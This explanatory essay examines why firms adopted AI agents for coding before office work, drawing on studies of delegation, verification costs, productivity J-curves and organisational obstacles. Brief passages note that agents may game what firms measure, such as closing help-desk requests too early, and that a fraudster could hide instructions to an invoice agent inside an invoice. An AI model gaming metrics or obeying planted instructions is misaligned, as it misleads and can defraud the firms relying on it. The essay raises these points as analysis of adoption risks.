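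Fortune picked these companies from those that ranked highest for agent use in its survey, and their executives described their own projects. Salesforce and Adobe also sell agents. Their admissions of failure are more credible than their reports of savings, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. Even so, executives tend to tell a magazine about failures they have already fixed.

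### Anthropic as its own customer

AI companies have fewer obstacles to using agents than almost anyone. Their staff understand the tools and get new models early. Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce to see what happens under these conditions. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports that the researchers used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, workplace messages and hiring scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. This is better evidence than Anthropic's earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far off.

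Agents began working more hours than employees in March 2026, and by August they worked six hours for every employee hour. Output per person also rose. Engineers' code commits grew fivefold in six months, sales representatives closed more deals each, and staff processed more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

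The results for sales and contracts are the most relevant to the adoption gap, but also the easiest to explain in other ways. Anthropic's business grew very fast in 2026. When demand soars, each sales representative closes more deals and the legal staff handle more contracts, even without agents. Following the same person over time rules out the explanation that better employees adopted the tools first, but it doesn't rule out rising demand, because demand and the use of agents grew in the same months. A company with flat sales would be a better test.

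*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. A model that is twice as fast would shorten that session to 90 minutes, while a person who answers twice as fast would shorten it to 60. Better models therefore bring smaller and smaller gains in speed unless they also need less attention. The waiting may be harmless for an employee who is busy with another agent in the meantime, but it limits how much the agents produce.

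The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. Even nontechnical employees would need about half of the working week to read everything their agents write, so they can't be reading all of it. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth in the workforce explains part of the increase, but it was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

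Employees outside engineering use agents for ordinary office work, such as monitoring email and calendars, making to-do lists from messages and preparing briefings before meetings. Some jobs also changed more deeply. A team that used to write short texts for the company's website began using AI for them in the spring of 2026, then moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Part of that team's work might now appear under software in usage records. As firms automate office work, some of it may well become work on AI systems, which would make coding look even more dominant in the records.

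Anthropic's own researchers carried out the study, and the company profits when others conclude that they should use agents as heavily as it does. One employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so some of the agents' hours may reflect the company's expectations more than the needs of the work. The unflattering results, including the waiting, the extra meetings and a fall in the junior share of technical hires from 27% to 9%, make the study more credible, but few companies could copy the conditions.

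### OpenAI's lawyers and everyone else's

OpenAI has gone through a similar change with Codex. In June 2026, 97.9% of its active employees used it, according to *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026), a summary of the study by Johnston and colleagues in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In August 2025 the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. By June 2026 Codex's share was over 90%, in legal, finance and human resources as well as in engineering.

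Outside OpenAI, the average person in a legal role generated only 1.9% of their tokens in Codex. The share was much higher at OpenAI. Its lawyers can't be using a tool that is dozens of times better at legal work than the one other firms can buy, so the tool's ability explains little of the difference. The gap is probably the best evidence that firms could use agents in office work far more than they do.

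OpenAI's lawyers have advantages that other legal departments lack. Other departments have to decide whether they may send confidential contracts to OpenAI, while OpenAI's lawyers are sending them to their own employer. They can also ask the people who built Codex for help, and they work at a company that replaced its usual chatbot with the agent for nearly everyone. An insurance company can't easily get these advantages by buying licenses.

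It is also unclear how much legal work the tokens represent. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting Codex and ChatGPT together, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. An agent generates plans, searches and drafts that a chatbot's user never asks for, so moving the same job from ChatGPT to Codex raises the token count even if the final document is identical. The 90% share is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a lawyer who gave Codex one job in three could easily generate 90% of their tokens there.

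Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. Four of the study's six authors worked at OpenAI, the other two were paid contractors, and the reviewers included OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Outsiders can't check the staff figures, but they are plausible, since employees of an AI company would be expected to use its main agent. It is still unclear how much better or faster the legal department's work has become, and token counts don't measure this.

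## Why coding came first

Agents do somewhat better at coding than at most office work in tests, and programmers seem to gain somewhat more from them than other workers do, but neither difference is nearly as large as the difference in use. Much of the remaining gap may exist because it is unusually easy to give an agent a programming job and check the result.

### Checking code by running it

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can run the program to see whether the bug is gone. Most serious software also has tests, which are small programs that run one piece of the code and compare the result with the correct one. Writing tests takes time, but a computer can then run them after every change.

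In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku puzzle, are much easier to check than to do. Reading someone else's code is tedious, but good tests make it quick to check any solution. Programmers were already writing tests to stop colleagues from breaking each other's work, so a way of checking coding agents existed before the agents did.

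In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the same idea to explain the early adoption of AI in general. They argue that the first widely used systems were concentrated in tasks whose output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. That explains office chatbots as well as coding tools. Code differs from other uses once agents do the work. An agent may change thousands of lines in an hour, which nobody can check in seconds by reading, but it can run the tests itself and keep working until they pass.

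For example, in March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had a coding agent speed up Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old software for building web pages. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid did its main job 53% faster. Willison believes the effort would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 tests.

### Undoing mistakes and finding the facts

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists the features of a task that should determine how people delegate it. One is whether anyone can undo the result. The paper contrasts reversible tasks, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending an email, deleting a database or making a financial trade.

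Programmers can undo almost anything before they release it, because they use software that records every change and can restore any earlier version. An agent can work on a copy of the project, which the programmer can throw away if the work is bad. After release, mistakes can be as permanent as in any other work. For example, a bug may delete customers' data.

Reversibility probably explains less of coding's lead than it seems to. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, and most steps in an office job are lookups and drafts, which are also reversible. An accounts department may have good reason to keep an agent from messaging suppliers, but that reason doesn't apply to finding the purchase order or drafting the message.

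The DeepMind researchers' list also includes context. A coding agent finds much of what it needs in the project's files, including the code, the tests and the record of past changes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that coding was "the perfect first thing" for language models, because code is text and programmers already had tools that an agent could plug into. One is the "diff", which shows exactly which lines have changed. Nothing similar existed for slides, Karpathy said, so a company that wants an agent to edit presentations must first build a way to show people what it did.

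Even in software, though, the files often don't contain everything, and interviews at 12 companies found that scattered facts were a common obstacle.

### When handing over a job pays

A simple rule combines most of these explanations. The gain from giving a job to an agent is

gain = *W* − *A* − *S* − *C* − (1 − *p*)[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*],

where *W* is the labor saved, *A* the agent's cost, *S* the cost of instructing it and *C* the cost of checking its work. The agent gets the job right with probability *p*. If it gets the job wrong, the check catches the error with probability *d* and a person redoes the work at cost *R*. Otherwise the error gets through and causes a loss *L*.

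Suppose a programmer gives an agent a bug to fix and a clerk gives one a dispute with a supplier. The figures are invented, and the two jobs are alike except in what it takes to instruct the agent and check its work:

| | Bug fix | Supplier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Labor saved (*W*) | $200 | $200 |
| Agent's cost (*A*) | $5 | $5 |
| Instructing (*S*) | $10 | $60 |
| Checking (*C*) | $15 | $80 |
| Chance the work is right (*p*) | 80% | 80% |
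| Chance the check catches an error (*d*) | 95% | 60% |
| Redoing the work (*R*) | $200 | $200 |
| Loss from a missed error (*L*) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost of errors | $48 | $104 |
| **Gain** | **$122** | **−$49** |

A programmer can point an agent to a bug report and check its fix by running the tests, while a clerk has to explain an account's history to the agent and then reread the correspondence to judge whether its proposal is fair.

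The agent is equally good at both jobs, so a benchmark that counts right answers would give it the same score on each. But the firm gains $122 on one job and loses $49 on the other. Of that $171 difference, $115 comes from the cost of instructing and checking the agent, and $56 comes from the cost of errors.

Checking is also worth far more for the bug than for the dispute. If the programmer accepted the fix without running tests, the firm would lose $15 on average. A $15 check turns that loss into the $122 gain, an improvement of $137 after paying for the check. For the dispute, an $80 check only reduces the loss from $65 to $49.

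A better agent would change the clerk's decision. If the clerk checks the agent's work, delegating the dispute becomes profitable once the agent is right about 89% of the time. Without the check, it becomes profitable at 86.5%, because the clerk saves $80 on every dispute. As agents improve, delegating such disputes may therefore become profitable without checks before it does with them.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a more general version of this choice, in which workers also decide how thoroughly to check the AI's work. They show that the best choice can switch abruptly between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any, so two people with almost the same skill at spotting errors can behave very differently. If departments behave similarly, a modest difference in how easy their work is to check could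 produce a large difference in how much they use agents. This result comes from a model of rational workers, and nobody has shown that it explains the pattern in real firms.

In the model, workers and their employers can also want different things. Suppose the clerk values the saved time as much as the firm does, but would bear only $300 of the $1,000 loss from a missed error. Delegating the dispute without checking the result is then worth $75 to the clerk but costs the firm $65. A manager who expects this has a reason to ban the agent, even if a careful clerk could use it well.

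### How errors add up

Checking matters more on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 67% of the time, and 50 steps only 36% of the time.

If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent can then retry once, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 99.8%. The agent then completes all 50 steps about 89% of the time with the same underlying model.

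A coding agent often finds out about a mistake within seconds, because the program crashes or fails a test. An agent handling a dispute with a supplier may misread a contract early on and not find out until the supplier complains.

The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent tends to repeat its mistakes and the second try works only half the time, the 89% falls to about 58%. This is a realistic concern because about half of the top models' shortfall in Google's consistency test came from questions they got wrong every time. But many errors do no harm, and agents sometimes notice their mistakes without help.

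Handing work back and forth also takes effort, because the person must explain and check the job again each time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to do a step in a process when it also does the neighboring steps. Writing code, running it, reading the error message and correcting the code are consecutive steps that an agent can complete alone. If settling a dispute requires a phone call halfway through, a clerk has to take over from the agent and then hand the work back.

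### Training data and automatic rewards

AI companies can also train models better on tasks that are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for this: the model must be able to start over, it must be able to make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must reward them. Code with tests meets all three.

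Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify the result. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Ordinary tests give only a pass or a fail, but Wei notes that averaging results across many problems gives a graded score.

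Models can also learn from the large amount of code on the internet, which helps most with common kinds of programs. Karpathy found this when he wrote nanochat, a small system of about 8,000 lines for training a chatbot. He told Patel that coding agents handled the standard parts well but kept misunderstanding the rest because they expected it to follow the usual conventions. Having the context in files was not enough, since the agents could read all the code and still misunderstood it.

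An early lead in data may grow by itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model in which data make automated tasks more productive and also extend automation to new ones. How fast this happens depends on how much data from one task help with others. If coding data help little with negotiation, heavy use of coding agents would improve those agents without doing much to automate sales.

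Ease of training does not easily explain why AI agents were used for coding before payroll. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had AI models rate nearly 18,000 tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The eight criteria included how the result could be verified and whether developers could simulate the setting cheaply. Computing occupations averaged 56.1 out of 100, slightly ahead of office support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Payroll clerks scored 75 and tax preparers 71.

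Agents are not common in payroll even though the work is rated highly trainable, so trainability does not by itself decide where people use them. The ratings come from AI models reading short task descriptions, which is a weakness, although three different models ranked the occupations almost identically. The ratings also measure what developers could train AI to do, not what they have chosen to do so far. Building a simulated payroll office for training costs money up front, and according to the study, low wages in some of the highest-scoring jobs weaken the case for spending it. Much of the material needed to train AI on code already existed.

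### Programmers as makers and customers

AI companies also chose to concentrate on code. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which answers simple questions badly, with its paid coding agent, which can restructure a large program in an hour. He said coding had progressed rapidly because programs can score the results automatically, and because businesses value the work so much that AI companies have the largest part of their teams focus on improving it.

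AI companies also need code themselves. Their engineers use coding agents all day, notice the failures and know how to fix them, while few of their staff prepare tax returns or chase late payments. This must have helped coding come first, but it is hard to tell how much, because paying customers would have pushed the companies toward coding anyway. According to Patel, coding dominated the revenue that AI companies earned through their APIs by October 2025. No company publishes how it divides its training effort between coding and other work.

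Programmers outside the AI companies build agents as well. *Who Delegates to AI?* bases its index on about 888,000 published "skills", files of instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job. Most contributors are technically skilled early adopters, and computer programmers and software testers rank highest in the index. But management analysts come third, ahead of software developers, and production planning clerks come thirteenth.

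These people have evidently written instructions for a good deal of office work too. The index compares the wording of skills with the wording of job tasks, so it may favor occupations with vaguely worded tasks, and a published skill may have no users. Still, the index weakens the idea that office agents are rare because nobody has built any. It also correlates more strongly with the ratings of trainability (0.56) than with actual use of Claude (0.26).

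Programmers had less to learn before they could use these tools. Bick and colleagues found that people who do tasks where AI is popular are also more likely to use it for their other tasks, as if they made a one-time effort to learn it and then applied it elsewhere. Programmers would have made that effort early, because coding offered an obvious benefit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them plenty of time to find other uses. This fits the growing share of data analysis and documents in Claude Code, and suggests that coding leads partly because programmers started earlier.

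### Cases that fit badly

**Customer service** should have succeeded early according to some of these explanations and late according to others. Karpathy told Patel he would look for automation in call centers first, because the work is digital, repetitive and limited to a customer and a database. He expected AI to take about 80% of the volume, with people handling the rest and each supervising several AIs. But nobody can test a reply to an annoyed customer before sending it, and customers in Alibaba's trial disliked the agent even when it solved their problem.

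Under the delegation rule, firms might still use agents in customer service, because cheap failures and high volume can make up for the lack of a check. Suppose a routine chat saves $5 of labor, the agent costs 50 cents, nobody checks its work, it succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure costs $20. The gain is $2.50 per chat, so a $25,000 setup pays for itself after 10,000 chats. Customer service representatives have some of the highest observed exposure in Anthropic's data, and their share of tool calls may be small partly because each chat takes few calls.

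Legal drafting shares many of coding's advantages, since contracts are text, many are public, and a lawyer can undo any change before the client signs. The argument that coding came first because code is text doesn't work well for language tasks in general either. Patel told Karpathy that models had disappointed him at rewriting transcripts, and that a friend had tried examples, extra training and document search but still couldn't get them to write good study flashcards. Karpathy replied that code is more structured than most text, but admitted that he didn't have a very good answer.

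Checking is a more likely obstacle for lawyers. Wei notes that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a bad clause in a contract may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Because lawyers' time is expensive, saving it is worth more, but checking also costs more. *Who Delegates to AI?* found that the index falls as pay rises among occupations that need at least a master's degree. The paper suggests that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may choose not to turn it into routines. But OpenAI's own legal staff generate most of their tokens in Codex, so legal work is not inherently unsuited to agents.

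**Spreadsheets** can be harder to check than code, even though they also consist of files and formulas, people can keep old versions, and the totals can be compared with a bank statement. Wei uses data processing as an example of work that takes as long to check as to do, because the checker has to follow every step. The totals can match even when the entries are wrong, since two $500 mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A forecast can't be checked against a correct total until the year is over.

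Code that passes its tests can still be bad. The programmer Alperen Keles argues that tests reflect the judgment of whoever wrote them, and that no two people would write the same ones for the same system. A test may confirm that a discount is calculated correctly while the code around it is so tangled that the next change takes a week. Tests also don't show whether customers want the discount. Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says that because agents can now produce a working feature in hours, the bottleneck has moved to testing ideas.

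These problems quickly reduce the gain from the bug fix. If the tests catch only 60% of errors, as in the supplier dispute, the gain falls from $122 to $66. If the programmer must also read the code carefully, so that checking costs $80 in total, it falls to $1. Coding's advantage therefore depends on how far firms can trust automatic checks. Firms reported longer reviews after adopting agents, which suggests that many don't trust the checks completely.

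### Tests for other departments

Other departments could build more checks. Wei stresses that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. For supplier disputes, the manufacturer could write a program that compares each proposed settlement with the purchase order, the warehouse log and the contract. If the program cut the cost of checking from $80 to $20 and caught 90% of errors, the manufacturer would gain $59 by delegating a dispute instead of losing $49.

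If the program cost $20,000, it would pay for itself after about 340 disputes. A department with forty clerks might reach that number within months, but a small firm with 20 disputes a year would need 17 years, unless a software company sold the same program to many customers.

AI developers have begun to invest in training material for office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta records its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents, and that start-ups build virtual workplaces with an inbox, a chat program and a browser where AI can practice office jobs. Payroll, tax calculations and invoice matching look like the best candidates for this training, because rules determine most of the answers.

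Work that depends on taste or judgment is harder to check. Developers can write a list of requirements and have another model grade the work against it, but the AI judge in the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance work accepted nearly three times as many projects as people did. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the models share blind spots. They also expect agents to produce work that scores well on whatever a firm measures but misses what the firm wanted. For instance, an agent rewarded for closing help desk requests may close them too early.

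## Why firms are slow to use agents elsewhere

Programmers could start using agents without asking their employers to change much, because they already had tests, version histories and code reviews. An accounts department usually has to create the equivalents. Economists use the term complementary investment for the spending on data, training, processes and job roles that a firm needs before a new technology pays off. The standard historical example is the switch from steam to electricity in factories.

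### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building and powered the machines. Electric motors began to drive machinery in the 1880s. Yet by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts how the economic historian Paul David used this delay in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

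*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories electrified in three stages. First they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same long shafts. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Eventually they removed the shafts and gave every machine a motor. Electric drive saved a little energy, but the larger gain came from reorganizing the factory.

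David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines lined up in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant. US manufacturing output relative to the labor and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year.

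The owners who waited had good reason to, because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. After 1914 electricity became much cheaper, and by the early 1920s hourly wages had risen 50% to 70% faster than prices over ten years, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright therefore argue that technology alone does not explain the surge.

An invoice agent that sends every result to the same clerk for the same approvals is a little like the large motor turning the old shaft. Changing an approval rule doesn't require tearing down a building, but offices also have old systems that still work, and replacing them may not be worth the cost yet.

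### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this history into a general model. They start from the usual way of measuring productivity:

output growth = (*a* × capital growth) + (*b* × labor growth) + productivity growth,

where *a* and *b* are the shares of output that go to capital and labor. Productivity growth is whatever remains after the first two terms. The calculation goes wrong when a firm uses labor and capital to build something that nobody records, such as a new process or a trained team.

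Suppose the manufacturer's forty clerks process 80,000 invoices a year, or 2,000 each. In the first year with an agent, eight of them stop processing invoices to write down the department's rules, correct supplier records and test the agent. The other 32 process 64,000 invoices, so output per clerk, counting all forty, falls by 20%. The department has also produced a set of rules and clean records, but these don't count as output. From the second year on, all forty clerks work with the agent and process 100,000 invoices, or 2,500 each. Output per clerk is 25% higher than at the start, but part of that gain is a return on the first year's preparation, which the accounts didn't record as an investment.

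Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, and a graph of the measurement error over time looks like a J. Over five years the department processes 464,000 invoices instead of 400,000. A manager who judged the project after twelve months would see only the 20% drop.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of these hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a firm far above the cost of its recorded assets, some of the difference may be the value of processes and skills that its accounts leave out. Some may also come from investors being too optimistic, as they may be about AI.

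The J-curve can also be used to excuse poor results. In its first years, a technology that will never succeed looks the same as one that will, so a dip in productivity alone is not evidence of later gains.

### Evidence of a dip and a recovery

The best evidence comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 and found that plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. For plants on the borderline of adopting AI, the estimated loss was about 44%, which McElheran and colleagues don't regard as typical.

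Measurement error does not fully explain these losses. Factories that used AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster, especially young ones, but this result covers only the businesses that survived. Most of the AI made predictions and recommendations, for instance by spotting defects in photographs of products, and was not generative.

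In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score each firm's AI use from the passages on AI in annual reports. Scores ran from 1, for no current use, to 5, for AI embedded across the business. In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5, but the share was 70% among software and services firms and zero among banks and insurers. About 85% of banks scored 3, which Yu and colleagues describe as a pilot stage.

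Profit margins in the technology sector followed a J shape, averaging 14.4% at level 1, 12.4% at level 3 and 17.4% at level 5. However, the averages are for different firms at each level, and a very profitable firm can more easily afford to rebuild itself around AI. Yu and colleagues found no clear difference in revenue per employee and make no claim about cause.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a J-curve at US banks. Compared with similar banks, their return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the quarter before they first mentioned generative AI in their filings, and 0.3 points higher in the quarter when they did. A new technology is unlikely to improve a bank's results this quickly, and executives may prefer to announce AI projects in good quarters.

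Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills. This investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. The gains came from jobs that build up firm-specific knowledge, as the J-curve model would predict.

Brynjolfsson believes the whole US economy is now entering the "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. His co-author Daniel Rock attributes most of the growth to the machine learning of the 2010s and considers generative AI too new to show up in the figures, according to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's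 Just Getting Started*. If Rock is right, the 2025 figures are weak evidence about agents, and firms now introducing them could still be in the dip.

### What holds agents up inside a firm

Three quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in serious production, according to *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) by Forrester, which sells research and advice to these companies. Buying a better model would help with only some of the obstacles.

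Agents in real firms need knowledge that staff have never written down, and tests of office work mostly leave it out. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work in ideal cases but break down because nobody told the engineers about the exceptions. An exception might be a supplier whose rounded-up quantities the firm has always accepted. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), adds that each organization may have to teach its agents separately. What an agent learns about one manufacturer's suppliers is of little use to another manufacturer, and the two firms may not want to share their data.

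Even when the information an agent needs is recorded, the agent must be able to access it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use in factories was associated with cloud computing and newer analytics, but not with older on-premises computer systems. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms' adoption of generative AI depends on earlier investment in digital infrastructure, technical staff and the ability to coordinate work. It infers adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills, so it may miss firms that buy a finished product.

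Permissions are a separate problem because companies designed them for people. A clerk's account may give access to far more than the clerk ever looks at, and an agent using that account could search all of it in minutes. Forrester recommends giving each agent its own login, only the permissions it needs, a complete log and a named person responsible for it, which few accounts departments have ever had to do for software.

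An invoice agent also reads messages from strangers and may be able to release payments. A fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, a trick that would not work on a clerk. In Forrester's 2026 security survey, 49% of security decision-makers named agents as a concern.

Somebody also has to answer for an agent's mistakes. Forrester calls the cost of making every agent action defensible to an auditor a "trust tax", and considers it too high at present. Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Semi-Executable Stack* that the EU AI Act requires logging, human oversight and continued monitoring for high-risk systems, so a firm must build these into its processes before it can use one. Most of these duties would probably apply to an agent that makes decisions about patients, but not to one that matches invoices.

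Hospitals have reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical records software company, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

Waiting can also be more profitable than building now. Suppose an invoice agent costs $100,000 to build today and saves $60,000 a year, and a ready-made product will do the same job for $20,000 next year. Over three years, a firm that builds now gains $80,000 and a firm that waits a year gains $100,000. Bandara and colleagues report that fear of obsolescence keeps organizations from committing to a design. Fast progress in AI can therefore delay its adoption, at least for agents that firms must build themselves. Running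 costs are also uncertain, because a firm can't easily predict how much computing an agent will use before trying it on real work.

Staff may also hide how much time an agent saves them, as some of the people in Anthropic's interviews did. A clerk who reports saving ten hours a week may be given ten more hours of work, but if the clerk keeps quiet, the manager sees only what the agent costs. In a survey of 281 readers by The Information, a technology news site, respondents said employee resistance was not a major hurdle and pointed to a lack of time and training instead. But such a survey would easily miss staff who hide the time they save.

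Finally, the people who decide where to use agents are often engineers. Bandara and colleagues observe that engineers who lead projects tend to pick technically convenient problems, even though many of the most valuable uses are in operations, finance and compliance. An engineer notices the tedious steps in releasing software but may never have seen anyone settle a dispute with a supplier. This evidence comes mostly from the experience of people who build agents or advise on them, some of whom work for companies that sell such services, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

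### The part of the work that agents don't touch

If agents take over only part of a process, the rest limits how much faster the whole can go. Let *f* be the share of the hours that agents can do and *s* how many times faster they do them. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If agents do the work that takes 40% of a process's hours, and do it five times as fast, the whole process runs 1.47 times as fast. If they do that work instantly, the process runs 1.67 times as fast, and a better model can improve on that only by taking over more of the work. If the agents work instantly but people spend a tenth of the original hours checking the output, the process runs 1.43 times as fast.

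Changing the process can speed it up more. Suppose the firm drops approvals for small sums and agrees on standard terms with its suppliers, which halves the 60% that people still do. With the agents doing their part instantly, the process now runs 3.33 times as fast as it did originally. This reorganization has the same kind of effect as the new factory layouts of the 1920s, but managers, auditors and suppliers must agree to it.

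The same limit applies to software. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. Instant coding would make developers at the low end 1.1 times as fast and those at the high end 2.6 times as fast. They also point out that the developers in the study of GitHub wrote eight times as many lines of code with agents but made only 30% more releases. By the formula, this would happen if writing code had been about a quarter of the work. This estimate is rough because releases differ in size and the developers may have changed their working hours.

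The limit rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is 1.67 when agents do 40% of the hours, 5 when they do 80%, and 20 when they do 95%. A firm might see modest gains for years and then, if agents ever become able to do the last few tasks, large gains within a short time.

### Why the same obstacles slowed coding less

Most of these obstacles exist in software development too, but programmers had already removed or weakened several of them for their own reasons.

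| Obstacle | Why it slowed coding less |
|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge | Much of it is in the code and its history, and the person instructing the agent usually knows the rest |
| Access to systems | Programmers already work through text commands and files, which an agent can use too |
| Permissions and security | An agent can work on a separate copy of the project |
| Liability | A colleague reviews changes before release, as before |
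| Running costs | Programmers are well paid, so an hour saved is worth more |
| Choice of use | The people who choose the uses are choosing for themselves |
| Hidden savings | Extra code is visible in the project's records, whatever the programmer reports |

The most important difference is probably that programmers could start using agents on their own. A developer can try an agent on a bug right away, while a clerk who wants an agent to settle disputes needs the IT department, the security team and the head of finance. Software also faces few regulatory barriers, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. Where it does face them, as at the company that could not use its agents for safety work, adoption has stalled much as it has elsewhere.

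The J-curve applies to coding too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the curve, because firms have adopted the tools faster than the habits of specifying and verifying work that the tools require. The longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton measured fit this account. If this account is right, coding is ahead of other departments more in adopting AI than in reorganizing work around it.

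### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly. They argue that four stages each have their own speed limit: inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and spreading them as organizations and laws adapt. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through experience, but they took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing.

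They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that the share has since risen to 6.3%. That is still small, but it has grown much faster than factory electrification did in its first decades.

According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, better models will not remove the barriers to adoption, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change expectations about the pace of adoption. This makes the forecast of slow adoption hard to test in the short run, but it would clearly be wrong if large firms in regulated industries rebuilt most of their office work around agents within a few years.

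Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that large companies had yet to transform their work with AI because the models lacked abilities that people have, rather than because "the management is too stodgy". He reached this conclusion after spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his show. The main missing ability was learning on the job. A new clerk makes mistakes, hears about them and is much better after six months, while a model of that time began each task with only what somebody had written down for it.

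Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, wrote that AI companies were paying to train models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be wasted effort if the companies were close to a model that could learn like a person.

Patel sees the first obstacle, the firm's unwritten knowledge, as a limit of the software. New employees also arrive without that knowledge, but they pick it up. He thinks firms would adopt agents quickly if the agents could do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that responsibility and law will remain obstacles even if an agent learns every supplier's habits. People will still have to decide what the firm wants and answer for what it delivers, and society can choose to keep it that way.

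OpenAI's lawyers use Codex heavily, which is some evidence against Patel's 2025 position, since other legal departments could buy the same agent. But the lawyers may have supplied all the unwritten knowledge themselves.

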